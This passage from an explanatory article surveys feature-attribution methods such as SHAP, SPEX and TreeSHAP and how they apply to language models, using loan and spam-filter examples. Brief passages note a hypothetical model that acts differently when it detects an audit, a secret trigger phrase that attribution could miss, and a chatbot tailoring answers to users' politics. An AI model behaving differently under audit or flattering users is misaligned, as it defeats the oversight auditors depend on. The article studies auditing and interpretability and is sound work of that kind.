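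Some of the reported benefit may be real but different from what the fraud trials measured. Respondents most often wanted explanations to understand patterns in data or to increase trust (20 of 34 each), and 18 wanted to debug or improve a model. Debugging resembles the tasks in LIME's original studies, where explanations did well, so a developer who used them to find a faulty feature could truthfully report a significant benefit. A sense of success is less reliable among those who wanted to understand patterns in data, because many researchers mistake a description of the model for a description of the world. A team that wanted to increase trust could count its explanations as a success as soon as users felt more confident, as the fraud analysts did, even if their decisions did not improve.

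## How far do these methods carry over to large language models?

A bank could replace its decision trees with a large language model that reads the applicant's letter and answers "approve" or "decline". The model takes a prompt, which is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and calculates how probable each possible next token is. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

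LIME and Kernel SHAP need only inputs and outputs, so the bank can still remove parts of the letter, rerun the model and fit a weighted sum. But the model now outputs text instead of a risk score, and the letter has hundreds of words, while the application form had perhaps a dozen boxes.

### Choosing a number to explain

LIME and SHAP explain a number, so researchers have to turn a language model's answer into one. This is easy if the model can give only two answers. For example, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a true-or-false question and explained the log probability of "True" minus that of "False".

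For longer answers, researchers usually keep the original answer and measure how probable it remains after each change to the prompt. Suppose the model wrote "Declined because of two missed payments". For each altered version of the letter, the program calculates the average log probability of the tokens in that sentence. A paragraph gets a high score if removing it sharply lowers this average.

This number depends on wording as well as meaning. An altered letter might lead the model to write "Refused owing to two late payments", which makes the original sentence less probable even though the decision and the reason are the same. The calculation also requires the model's probabilities. If a company's service returns only text, the bank has to use a cruder number, such as how often the model declines in repeated runs.

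When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the program can keep the original reasoning and change only the letter. A sentence's score then reflects only its direct effect on the final answer, and the reasoning may already repeat everything in that sentence that mattered. The program can instead have the model write new reasoning for every altered letter. The scores then also include each sentence's effect through the reasoning, but each run takes longer and depends more on chance.

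### Removing words

Kang and colleagues replace each removed word with a placeholder that means "unknown word". In the copies they use to test an explanation, about half of the words are typically missing. Few real letters look like that, so a word's score may reflect both the loss of its meaning and the effect of damaged text on the model.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, instead replace words with neutral ones. They explain why FinBERT, a language model for financial text, rates a sentence about a company's "strong earnings" as very positive (0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1). Their baseline sentence drops "strong" and changes "earnings" to "financial statement", and FinBERT rates it at −0.04. "Strong" then gets 0.95 of the credit and "earnings" 0.05. The altered sentences are easier to read than sentences with gaps, though "reported strong financial statement" is still odd English.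 A person also has to write the replacements, which is impractical for thousands of letters.

Removing whole sentences or sections leaves more natural text and fewer pieces to score, but a score for a paragraph doesn't show which of its statements mattered.

### Words that depend on each other

Interactions between words are common in language. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which is correct here, since removing either word spoils the compliment. But a reader who sees "fails" marked positive can't tell that this is only because "never" comes before it.

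One of Chen and Guo's examples is small enough to work through. They asked BART-Large-MNLI, a language model that can sort texts into categories, which industry the company Upstart belongs to. Its description was "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace", and they removed "AI", "lending" or both:

| Words kept | Probability of "finance" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16% |
| "AI" only | 3% |
| "lending" only | 82% |
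| Both | 33% |

"Lending" adds 66 percentage points without "AI" and 30 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 48 points. "AI" subtracts 13 points without "lending" and 49 with it, so its Shapley value is −31. The real description contains both words, so deleting "AI" would add 49 points, 18 more than predicted from its Shapley value.

### Chance in the output

Programs often pick the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some conditions Shapley values meet for a fixed model can fail when the program draws a new output each time.

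Suppose the bank's model approves an applicant in 70% of runs, whether or not her letter opens with a greeting. If the program runs the model once with the greeting and once without, it may get "approve" the first time and "decline" the second, and wrongly attribute the difference to the greeting. Averaging 30 runs of each version helps, but the two averages will still typically differ by about 12 percentage points by chance. Reducing that difference to one point would take about 4,200 runs of each version.

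The scores may also fail to add up to the right total. In the Shapley formula, each group of words appears in several differences, and its value cancels out in the sum of the scores. If the program draws a new output every time the group comes up, the values no longer cancel exactly. Storing one value for each group restores the total, but the greeting can still get a nonzero score. Where the model's probabilities are available, using them avoids most of this noise.

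### What a long prompt costs

A prompt cut into 20 segments has 1,048,576 subsets. If the prompt is 1,000 tokens long and placeholders of equal length replace the removed segments, running the model on every subset would take about a billion input tokens. Sampling reduces this, but methods that detect interactions between segments still need many runs. Explaining one answer with 30,000 runs would take 30 million input tokens.

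Companies usually charge for language models by the token. At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, running a 1,000-token prompt once would cost a tenth of a cent, so an explanation that needs 30,000 runs would cost $30. With a 100,000-token prompt, such as a long contract, the same number of runs would cost $3,000. Longer texts also usually need more runs because they have more pieces to score.

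The cheapest approach is to remove one phrase at a time. For 100 phrases this takes 101 runs, or about 10 cents at the same price. However, it misses repeated information. If the letter mentions the missed payments twice, removing either mention may change nothing, in which case both would score zero.

### SPEX: searching for a few interactions

The obvious way to include interactions is to score every pair of words, every group of three and so on, but a 100-word text has about 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier methods at about 20 inputs, although a version restricted to pairs handled up to 63 in their tests. Their method, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), handles about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

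SPEX describes the model's response to missing words with a Fourier transform, which here means a sum of simple patterns:

f(m) = Σ F(k) × (−1)^(number of words in k that are present in m)

Here m is an altered copy of the text, k is a group of words, and F(k) is the group's coefficient. The sum runs over all groups, including the empty one. For the three spam filters that look for "free" and "prize", the coefficients are:

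| Group of words | Model A (needs both) | Model B (half for each) | Model C (needs either) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "free" | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| "prize" | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The coefficient for both words distinguishes the filters, whereas SHAP gave every word 0.5 in all three. The formula that converts these coefficients into Shapley values shows why:

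φᵢ = −2 × Σ F(k) / |k|, summed over groups k that contain i and have an odd number of words

The pair has an even number of words, so its coefficient drops out, and each word gets −2 × (−0.25) = 0.5.

A text of 1,000 words has about 10³⁰¹ coefficients, far too many to calculate. If nearly all of them are close to zero, SPEX can find the large ones in three steps:

1. It chooses which words to remove according to a pattern that sorts the coefficients into 256 bins, and measures the total in each bin. Because few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
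2. It repeats the measurements after switching a chosen set of words from kept to removed, or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words. The pattern of sign changes over 55 such switches identifies the group, even if the measurements are slightly noisy. SPEX borrows this step from the error-correcting codes that engineers use to recover messages sent over bad connections.
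3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other bins that contain it. This may leave another bin with only one large coefficient, so the program repeats the search until it finds no more.

SPEX sorts the coefficients into 256 bins in three different ways, so a text of 1,000 words takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs (the 56 is the 55 switches plus the original pattern). A text of 100 words takes 31,488. With 16 bins, these numbers fall to 2,688 and 1,968, but SPEX can recover fewer interactions.

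Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and on 100 examples from each of two question-answering collections. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP asks questions that involve counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. The models were DistilBERT, a small text classifier, for the reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the questions. For each text, the team made 10,000 new copies with random gaps and checked how well each explanation predicted the model's outputs. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse:

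| Text, and the pieces scored | Number of pieces | SPEX | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, words | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, words | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
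| DROP, words | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

SPEX beat LIME on every kind of text, but its lead was smaller on the longest texts, where it has its main advantage over older interaction methods. The assumption that few interactions matter held up well for the reviews. SPEX needed only about 82 coefficients on average for those with more than 1,000 words.

The test on which Kernel SHAP did so badly doesn't measure what SHAP is designed to provide. Shapley values have to add up to the full prediction, and Kernel SHAP gives most weight to copies that are nearly complete or nearly empty, whereas the test copies are about half full. Even exact Shapley values can do badly on this test. For the spam filter that needs both words, they have an R² of 0.33, compared with 0.67 for a weighted sum fitted equally to all four messages. Kang and colleagues call SHAP's decline on longer texts unsurprising.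 The results still show that SHAP values are a poor way to predict what a language model will do when several words are removed.

HotpotQA also has human labels marking the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. This is encouraging, but the labels don't show which sentences the model used. If a model guessed correctly from one sentence, the explanation should differ from the labels.

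A test on a trick question is more informative about the model. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley to save five people, so that the trolley was already heading away from the five. They added that pulling the lever might cause physical strain, because "you haven't yet stretched". The statement "You should not pull the lever" is then true, but GPT-4o mini answered "False" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which fits the suspicion that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

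The Llama model was right only 11.8% of the time, and SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which is about stretching. When the team deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. The increase is surprising because the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. Deleting it was also a direct check of the explanation, which few of the other examples have. The model still got most answers wrong, so the sentence was only a small part of the problem.

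### ProxySPEX: fewer runs

In *ProxySPEX*, the same group (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce the number of runs. They observed that important interactions tend to build on smaller ones. If three words matter together, the individual words and some of the pairs usually matter too. They checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images by taking the groups of words or image patches with the largest coefficients and removing one word or patch at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

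Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, because each branch adds one condition to those above it. ProxySPEX therefore makes copies of the input with random gaps, runs the language model on them and trains an ensemble of boosted trees (trees fitted one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it) to predict the outputs. It calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly from their branches and keeps the largest. In the tests, about 200 coefficients predicted the outputs nearly as well as the full set. The method needs access to the internals of the trees, but not to those of the language model.

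With 100 pieces of text, ProxySPEX would need between about 1,300 and 5,300 runs at the settings Butler and colleagues tested, compared with SPEX's 31,488. For a 1,000-token prompt at $1 per million tokens, those runs would cost between about $1.30 and $5.30. They report that ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs, and illustrate this with DistilBERT on film reviews and CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. ProxySPEX was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because training its decision trees also takes time.

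The team tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned images from MS-COCO. It predicted the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than Lasso, which fits one score per piece. Removing the pieces that ProxySPEX ranked as most influential changed the outputs over 20% more than removing those that Lasso ranked highest. The comparison didn't include SHAP, which had done worse than Lasso in the SPEX tests.

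These results depend on the assumption that large interactions build on small ones. The boosted trees did poorly in a simulation where only groups of five features mattered and none of their subsets did. Ordinary text may rarely behave like that, but a password or a secret trigger phrase could, since its parts have no effect on their own. The question-answering tests also used only small Llama models (the main text and the appendix give different versions, with 8 and 3 billion parameters), so it is unclear whether a few nested interactions describe much larger models equally well.

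Both teams admit that interactions are harder for people to interpret than single scores. A loan officer can read six scores next to an application, but she can't do much with 200 coefficients, some of which concern four words at once. A program therefore has to select or summarise them, and it may leave out the one she needs.

### Explaining a substitute for the model

Some methods need fewer runs of the language model because they calculate Shapley values for something other than its response to missing text. One is *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which is designed for answers based on documents. It scores the tokens of a document for each token of the answer, so a user can ask where the "2019" in an answer came from.

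TokenShapley stores each token in the document with an embedding of the words before it. An embedding is a list of numbers from inside a neural network that represents a piece of text. To explain "2019", the program computes the embedding of the question and the answer up to that point, then finds the document tokens whose stored embeddings are similar. It predicts the next token by a vote among these tokens. A document token gets credit if including it in the vote changes the result from wrong to right.

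TokenShapley can calculate Shapley values for this voting game exactly and quickly, without altering any prompts. If two places in the document are followed by "2019" and either would be enough to win the vote, each gets half of the credit. But the vote is a substitute for the language model, so TokenShapley could credit the sentence that mentions the year even if the model had learned it in training and would have written "2019" without the document. The method also needs embeddings, so it isn't model-agnostic in the sense that LIME and Kernel SHAP are.

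Xiao and colleagues compared it with three other methods on five datasets. One matches tokens in the answer to tokens in the document by the similarity of their embeddings. Another, ContextCite, works much like LIME: it removes random sentences from the document, reruns the model and fits a weighted sum. The third compares the answer with whole passages or sentences, using embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. It scored lowest on all five datasets, so the table leaves it out. The results below are for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, except that the paper gives only one set of figures for Natural Questions, without naming the model:

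| Dataset and measure | TokenShapley | Embedding similarity | ContextCite (64 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum, correct passage | 92.5% | 83.9% | Not tested |
| Verifiability-Granular, correct passage | 82.2% | 70.8% | Not tested |
| KV Retrieval, correct entry | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Natural Questions, match with labelled sentences (0 to 1) | 0.417 | 0.178 | 0.405 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, drop in the answer's log probability | 1.01 | 0.72 | 1.38 |

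The first four rows measure whether a method finds the passage that supports the answer. TokenShapley does this well, although part of its lead may come from a weak rerun of the competing method, embedding similarity. On QuoteSum with another model, Mistral, TokenShapley scored 92.2%. Embedding similarity scored 80.7% when Xiao and colleagues ran it, but 89.9% in its inventors' published results. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a plain text search would also score 100% on KV Retrieval.

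Only the last row tests what influenced the model, by removing the chosen sentences and measuring how much less probable the original answer becomes. ContextCite did better there, as expected, since it fits its scores to that same quantity. With 8 runs instead of 64, it fell behind TokenShapley at 0.88. TokenShapley may be preferable for checking an answer against its source, but a method that reruns the model is better for finding out why the model gave the answer.

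*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) replaces the model's output with its attention weights, the numbers inside most current language models that control how much each token draws on the others. The method multiplies each weight by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a change in that weight, and sets negative gradients to zero. One version of its value function adds up the results for the tokens in a group. Each token then adds the same amount whichever group it joins, so its Shapley value is its own number and contains no interactions.

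This avoids repeated runs, but it requires full access to the model, and Eggen and colleagues built it around classifiers that summarise a text in one special token. They say that the scores are faithful to the substitute, and describe the real model only to the extent that the substitute matches it.

### A bank's annual report

Chen and Guo applied Shapley values to a much larger model, GPT-5.2, without access to its inner workings. They gave it the section on risks from companies' annual reports and asked for a risk score from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extremely high). Scoring each word in a text of 10 or 20 pages would take far too much computation, so they treated everything under one risk heading as a single feature. An average report has about five headings, which gives only 32 combinations of headings to keep or remove. The text also stays readable when everything under a heading is removed.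 They repeated the calculation 30 times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of randomness.

One of their examples is the 2022 report of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. GPT-5.2 gave it an average score of 10.0, and the Shapley values divided this as follows:

| Risk heading | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 3.92–4.15 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 2.65–2.85 |
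| Operational | 1.02 | 0.94–1.10 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.93–1.08 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 0.89–1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0.20–0.25 |

The narrow intervals show that 30 repetitions were enough to control the noise, but they don't account for the choice of prompt, headings or baseline. Chen and Guo suggest using the previous year's report as the baseline instead of an empty text, which would explain what had changed and could give quite different scores.

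They consider the result reasonable because the report stressed both credit and liquidity problems. But they also say the bank failed mainly because rising interest rates cut the value of its long-term investments while its customers, many of them start-ups, withdrew their deposits. Those are market and liquidity risks, yet the credit section scored almost 50% higher. The scores may accurately describe a GPT-5.2 rating that gives credit risk too much weight. GPT-5.2 also gave Wells Fargo's 2024 report an average rating of 10.0, so a top rating evidently doesn't single out a bank about to collapse, and dividing the rating precisely among the report's sections doesn't make it more informative.

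### What the scores can and can't answer

A refused applicant might ask whether the model would still have declined her without the paragraph about her divorce. Someone can find out by removing the paragraph and rerunning the model, and scores from LIME, SHAP or SPEX can help them decide which paragraphs to try. The same approach works when a user wants to know which of ten documents changed a search assistant's answer. The developer of a larger system may be able to investigate these questions without access to the model's inner workings.

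Butler and colleagues separate this question, "what combinations of inputs matter?", from how the model computes its answer. A score for the divorce paragraph doesn't show whether the model used divorce as a sign of lower income, counted it as a fault in itself or responded to the paragraph's emotional tone. Each possibility would need different follow-up tests, such as one using a letter that mentions both a divorce and a high income.

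The scores also don't reveal a model's knowledge or goals. Suppose the bank's model had learned to approve weak applicants whenever it detected an audit. Scores for an ordinary letter would show which of its words mattered, but they wouldn't point to audits, because the letter doesn't mention any. Someone would have to suspect the behaviour and write a prompt that triggers it.

Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to study a model's internal parts, by treating attention heads (the separate units that calculate attention weights) as features and switching groups of them off. In a test on 96 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they could remove more heads without losing accuracy on history questions when they selected them with ProxySPEX than with Lasso. Only people who can access and modify the model's internals can do this kind of analysis. It also took 5,000 runs and about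 two and a half hours on a data-centre processor for each group of three layers.

Prompting the model to explain its decision, or reading the reasoning it wrote before answering, is much easier than using these methods. A sentence such as "I declined because of the missed payments" is also far easier to understand than a list of coefficients. However, Kang and colleagues object that such an explanation is another output of the same model and has the same weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT produced made-up references when answering medical questions. The model's explanation may still be right, and the bank can test it by removing the missed payments from the letter and running the model again. If the model still declines, the missed payments were not necessary for the decision, although they may have been one of several sufficient reasons.

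## What does it cost to work on any model?

LIME and Kernel SHAP are general in three separate ways. They need only a model's outputs (access), they describe every model with one additive score per feature (form), and they give the same scores whatever the reader wants to know (purpose). Other methods are general in some of these ways but not others:

| Method | What it needs from the model | What it returns |
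|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Outputs | One score per feature, for any question |
| TreeSHAP | The branches of the trees | One score per feature, for any question |
| Integrated Gradients | Slopes | One score per feature, for any question |
| SPEX | Outputs | Scores for groups of words as well |
| Direct queries | Outputs | The answer to one question |

Working from outputs alone seems to explain only some of the failures. TreeSHAP, which uses the model's internal structure, has less sampling noise and takes less computing time than methods that use only outputs. But TreeSHAP and Integrated Gradients, which also uses more than outputs, share most of the other failures, while SPEX and direct queries avoid them using outputs alone.

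### What TreeSHAP gains from the branches

Suppose a bank trains a small decision tree on 100 past applicants. The tree first splits them by whether they have missed payments. The 60 who have not get a predicted default risk of 10%. The tree then splits the other 40 by time in their current job. The 30 with a short time get 80% and the 10 with a long time get 40%. The refused applicant has missed payments and a short time in her job, so her predicted risk is 80%.

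*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) starts with a slow way of calculating a tree's output when some features are missing. As the program moves down the tree, it follows the applicant's answer at each question about a known feature. At a question about a missing feature, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. If only her time in the job is known, the program gives 60% of the weight to the first group, where her risk is 10%, and 40% to the leaf with a risk of 80%. The output is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 38%.

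Repeating this for every set of features takes time proportional to T × L × 2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and M the number of features. TreeSHAP computes the same scores in time proportional to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree.

It does this by walking down each tree once and tracking all the sets of known features together. In the example, the leaf with a risk of 80% receives 0.3 of the weight if both features are missing (0.4 × 0.75), 0.4 if only the time in the job is known, 0.75 if only the missed payments are known, and 1 if both are known. The Shapley formula treats all sets of the same size alike, so the program can store one number per size instead of one per set. At each leaf, it removes one feature at a time from these numbers and calculates how much knowing that feature changes the leaf's weight. It then adds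 up the results over all leaves and trees.

The fast method takes fewer steps because a path through a tree of depth 10 involves at most 10 features, however many the model has. For 1,000 such trees and 100 features, the slow method takes about 10³⁶ steps and the fast one about 100 million. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a model of this size in 0.08 seconds.

Exact calculation does not settle what a missing feature means. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP supports two value functions, which give different scores when features are correlated. The path-dependent one uses the shares along the branches, as above. The interventional one fills in missing features from a set of reference records. Suppose that 15 of the 60 applicants without missed payments also have a short time in their jobs, which makes 45 of the 100 overall. If only the missed payments are known, the path-dependent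 rule assumes a 75% chance of a short time in the job, and the interventional rule assumes 45%. The refused applicant's scores are then:

| Value function | Missed payments | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | +39 | +7 |
| Interventional | +33 | +13 |

Both rows are exact, and both add up to the 46 points between her risk and the average of 34%.

Access to the branches also makes more detailed explanations practical to compute. Lundberg and colleagues define SHAP interaction values, which split each feature's score into its own effect and its share of the joint effect with every other feature. The program calculates them by running TreeSHAP twice for each feature, once with that feature fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent. A model-agnostic method can need years of processor time to calculate these values. They would distinguish the three spam filters that got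 identical SHAP scores.

A method can read the branches and still do worse than SHAP. TreeInterpreter, which the fraud analysts also used, follows an input down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its question. Lundberg and colleagues show what can go wrong with two models of disease risk, in which all four combinations of fever and cough are equally common:

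- **First model.** The output is 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The tree asks about fever first. The average rises from 20 to 40 after a "yes" to fever and to 80 after a "yes" to cough, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40.
- **Second model.** A cough now adds another 10 points, with or without a fever. Because cough matters more, the tree asks about it first. The average rises from 25 to 50 after cough and to 90 after fever, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40.

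Cough has a larger effect in the second model, but its TreeInterpreter score falls from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. The scores differ because TreeInterpreter considers only the order in which the tree splits on features, whereas SHAP averages over all orders. Both TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP have full access to the model, but neither measurably improved the analysts' decisions in the second fraud trial.

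### Slopes from inside a network

Integrated Gradients uses the slopes inside a neural network, but the theorem that SHAP scores can be no better than guessing applies to it too. If income is the only feature, adding up the slopes between the baseline income and the applicant's gives the difference between the model's outputs at those two incomes, which anyone could get from two queries. To judge the effect of a small pay rise, the applicant needs the slope at her own income, which the method has access to but averages with all the others. Bilodeau and colleagues attribute the failure to the use of a distant baseline and the requirement that scores add up to a fixed total, neither of which depends on whether a method has access to the model's internals.

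The slope at her income answers her question if the raise is small enough, and she can estimate it from outputs alone by running the model at $50,000 and at $50,100. Access to the model's internals matters more for the amount of computation. One backward pass through an image network gives the slopes for every pixel, while estimating them from outputs takes at least one run per pixel.

Some methods that use a network's internals may hardly describe the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones and checking whether the map of influential pixels changes. A plain slope passes this test for the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, because its slopes are the weights w₁ and w₂. In a companion test, the researcher retrains the network on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable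 AI* (2024), a technical review, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed these tests despite having done well on other measures. Their maps did not depend on the network's weights or training data, so a developer using them to look for faults in the network would mostly see features of the photograph.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how far this result extends. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from the map of a random network. Ordinary backpropagation did the same, so the modified test gave no reason to prefer either method. The original result therefore depends partly on the pictures and the task, but it still shows that using a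 network's internals doesn't make a map faithful to the network.

Kernel SHAP can't fail in quite this way, because the photograph affects its scores only through the model's outputs. But SHAP doesn't automatically pass such tests, as the breast tumour classifier trained on random labels showed.

### The case for opening the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than a model's outputs. It calls for "white-box" access, which covers the weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain the model, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. It also argues that explanations based on outputs alone often fail to identify which inputs cause an output, and that companies can manipulate these explanations.

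One of their examples is a chatbot that may adjust its answers to suit a user's politics. With outputs alone, an auditor can only try many conversations and look for differences. With access to the chatbot's internal activity, she can train a small classifier to predict from it whether the user seems liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this, the chatbot probably has no such information to act on, even in conversations that nobody has tried. A bank's auditor could use the same method to check whether a language model has inferred an applicant's religion from her letter. If a classifier succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use.

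The paper argues from a survey of existing work and does not test the same explanations with and without access to a model's internals. Its evidence is strongest on finding failures. With slopes, a program can search for inputs that make a model misbehave far more efficiently than by trial and error, although Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box searches are competitive on language models. Much of what they add for explaining single decisions is slope-based attribution, the family that includes Integrated Gradients. They also hope to explain decisions through the concepts a network represents internally, but call thorough analysis of large networks an open challenge.

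More recent evidence on such concepts is mixed at best. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into many candidate concepts. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which explanations of this kind were inadequate for steering a model's behaviour and did worse than simpler methods. Users also have to choose the autoencoder's architecture and how many concepts can be active at once, and no one has formally set out how these choices affect the explanation. LIME's users have the same problem when they choose the width of the neighbourhood.

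*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for auditing a system through its outputs, because repeated queries show how it would behave in practice, work for any design, and require the least from the company. The paper treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper and his co-authors are unlikely to disagree, since they also call queries useful.

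A model's outputs can show whether it treats two particular applications differently. Its internals are more useful for choosing which applications to try and for supporting claims about untried ones. For example, the guarantee for direct queries requires a limit on how sharply the model's output can change as its input changes, and queries alone can't establish that limit. An engineer with the weights of an ordinary neural network can calculate such a limit, though it may be too loose to be useful.

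### What patches of a photograph can't express

The form of an explanation can keep it from showing what a model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded, for example, that image patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Suppose that the model's output is the share of the picture that is sepia, and that LIME divides a sepia photograph into ten equal patches. Turning a patch grey lowers the output by 0.1, so each patch gets a score of 0.1. The weighted sum fits the model perfectly, and the scores are exact and stable, but they don't show that the model responds to colour. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested addressing poor explanations by showing the user how well the weighted sum fits, but that would make this explanation look excellent.

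More access to the model would not help if the explanation could only score patches, but scoring a different feature would. If someone converts the whole photograph to ordinary colours and runs the model again, the output falls from 1 to 0, so a single score for "sepia" explains the label. This takes two queries and no knowledge of the network, but the person has to think of testing colour first. Inspecting the network's internals might help them think of it, if they find a part that responds to sepia.

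LIME's general definition doesn't require an additive formula. Ribeiro and colleagues defined an explanation as a model from any readable family, such as weighted sums, decision trees or lists of rules. Because weighted sums worked quite well in their experiments, they used them for the rest of the paper and left the choice of a family to suit each classifier to later work. Lundberg and Lee then made the additive form part of their definition, and their uniqueness theorem applies only to explanations of that form. SPEX abandons this form and still uses only the model's outputs, though its explanations are harder to read.

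### One explanation for every question

A refused applicant, her lawyer and the bank's engineers may all look at the same list of SHAP scores, although they need to know different things:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Would $5,000 more income have changed the decision? | Run the model with $5,000 more |
| Would the decision be the same at another address? | Run the model with other postcodes |
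| Why is her predicted risk above the average? | SHAP, with all applicants as the reference |
| Which facts about her guarantee the refusal? | Search for a sufficient set of features, which needs a description of the model's workings |

SHAP is designed to answer only one of these questions, and two of the others can be answered from the model's outputs alone. Many of SHAP's apparent errors arise when people use its answer to the third question to answer the first. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore want users to define their task precisely before they choose a method.

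The second fraud trial led Amarasinghe and colleagues to a similar view. They call for methods that address specific uses instead of "general purpose" ones. In interviews after the trial, the analysts asked for several things that a list of six features did not give them:

- whether the highlighted features matched the reasons behind their own and their team's earlier decisions
- how accurate the explanations had been for previous transactions
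- a single window with everything important for the decision, so that they would not have to scroll

None of these requires access to the model's internals. The analysts also said that their managers change the criteria for a good decision by client and by season, such as for Black Friday. These suggestions came from three people, and the trial did not test whether following them would reduce the retailer's losses.

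Generality may also encourage people to use a method without deciding what the explanation is for. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 53% had chosen their explanation method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and only 29% because it had rigorous research behind it. Of the conference papers the same team reviewed, 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. A method that runs on any model without a stated question is easy to install, and therefore popular, but its users have no standard for judging the result.

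Still, an explanation without a fixed purpose can reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. An engineer probably wouldn't query a model about ID numbers, but she would notice one at the top of a list of scores. LIME's best results with people, on the message headers and the snow, also came from revealing unexpected problems. A list of scores therefore works better as a source of suspicions to test with direct queries than as an answer.

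### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes, as LIME and SHAP do, is likely to perpetuate bad practice and can cause serious harm. She says people should instead design models they can read, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It also says that most people who use machine learning do not try to build a readable model.

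If a bank used a scorecard that added two points for each missed payment and one for a short time in the job, an applicant could see exactly how her total was calculated and work out what would change it. The bank wouldn't need to fill in missing features or draw samples to explain the score. If the spam filter that needs only one of its two words were written as a readable rule, people could see that either word is enough, and nobody would have to divide the credit between them. The scorecard could still be unfair, and it would not show what causes people to default.

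Whether a readable model predicts as well as a black box depends on the data. For an application form with a dozen fields, a bank can easily find out by training both and comparing them on held-out cases. That comparison doesn't show whether people make better decisions with a readable model. Amarasinghe and colleagues did not test readable models in their fraud trial, but list them among the alternatives for future work.

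This solution is not available for every model. In 2026 Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues wrote that readable models are preferable where feasible, but that many modern models, including large language models, have no known version that is interpretable by design. For these, post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. A bank might still use the language model only to extract facts from the applicant's letter, such as the number of missed payments, and use a scorecard to make the decision. A person could then check the extracted facts against the letter and the decision against the scorecard.

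### The promise about future classifiers

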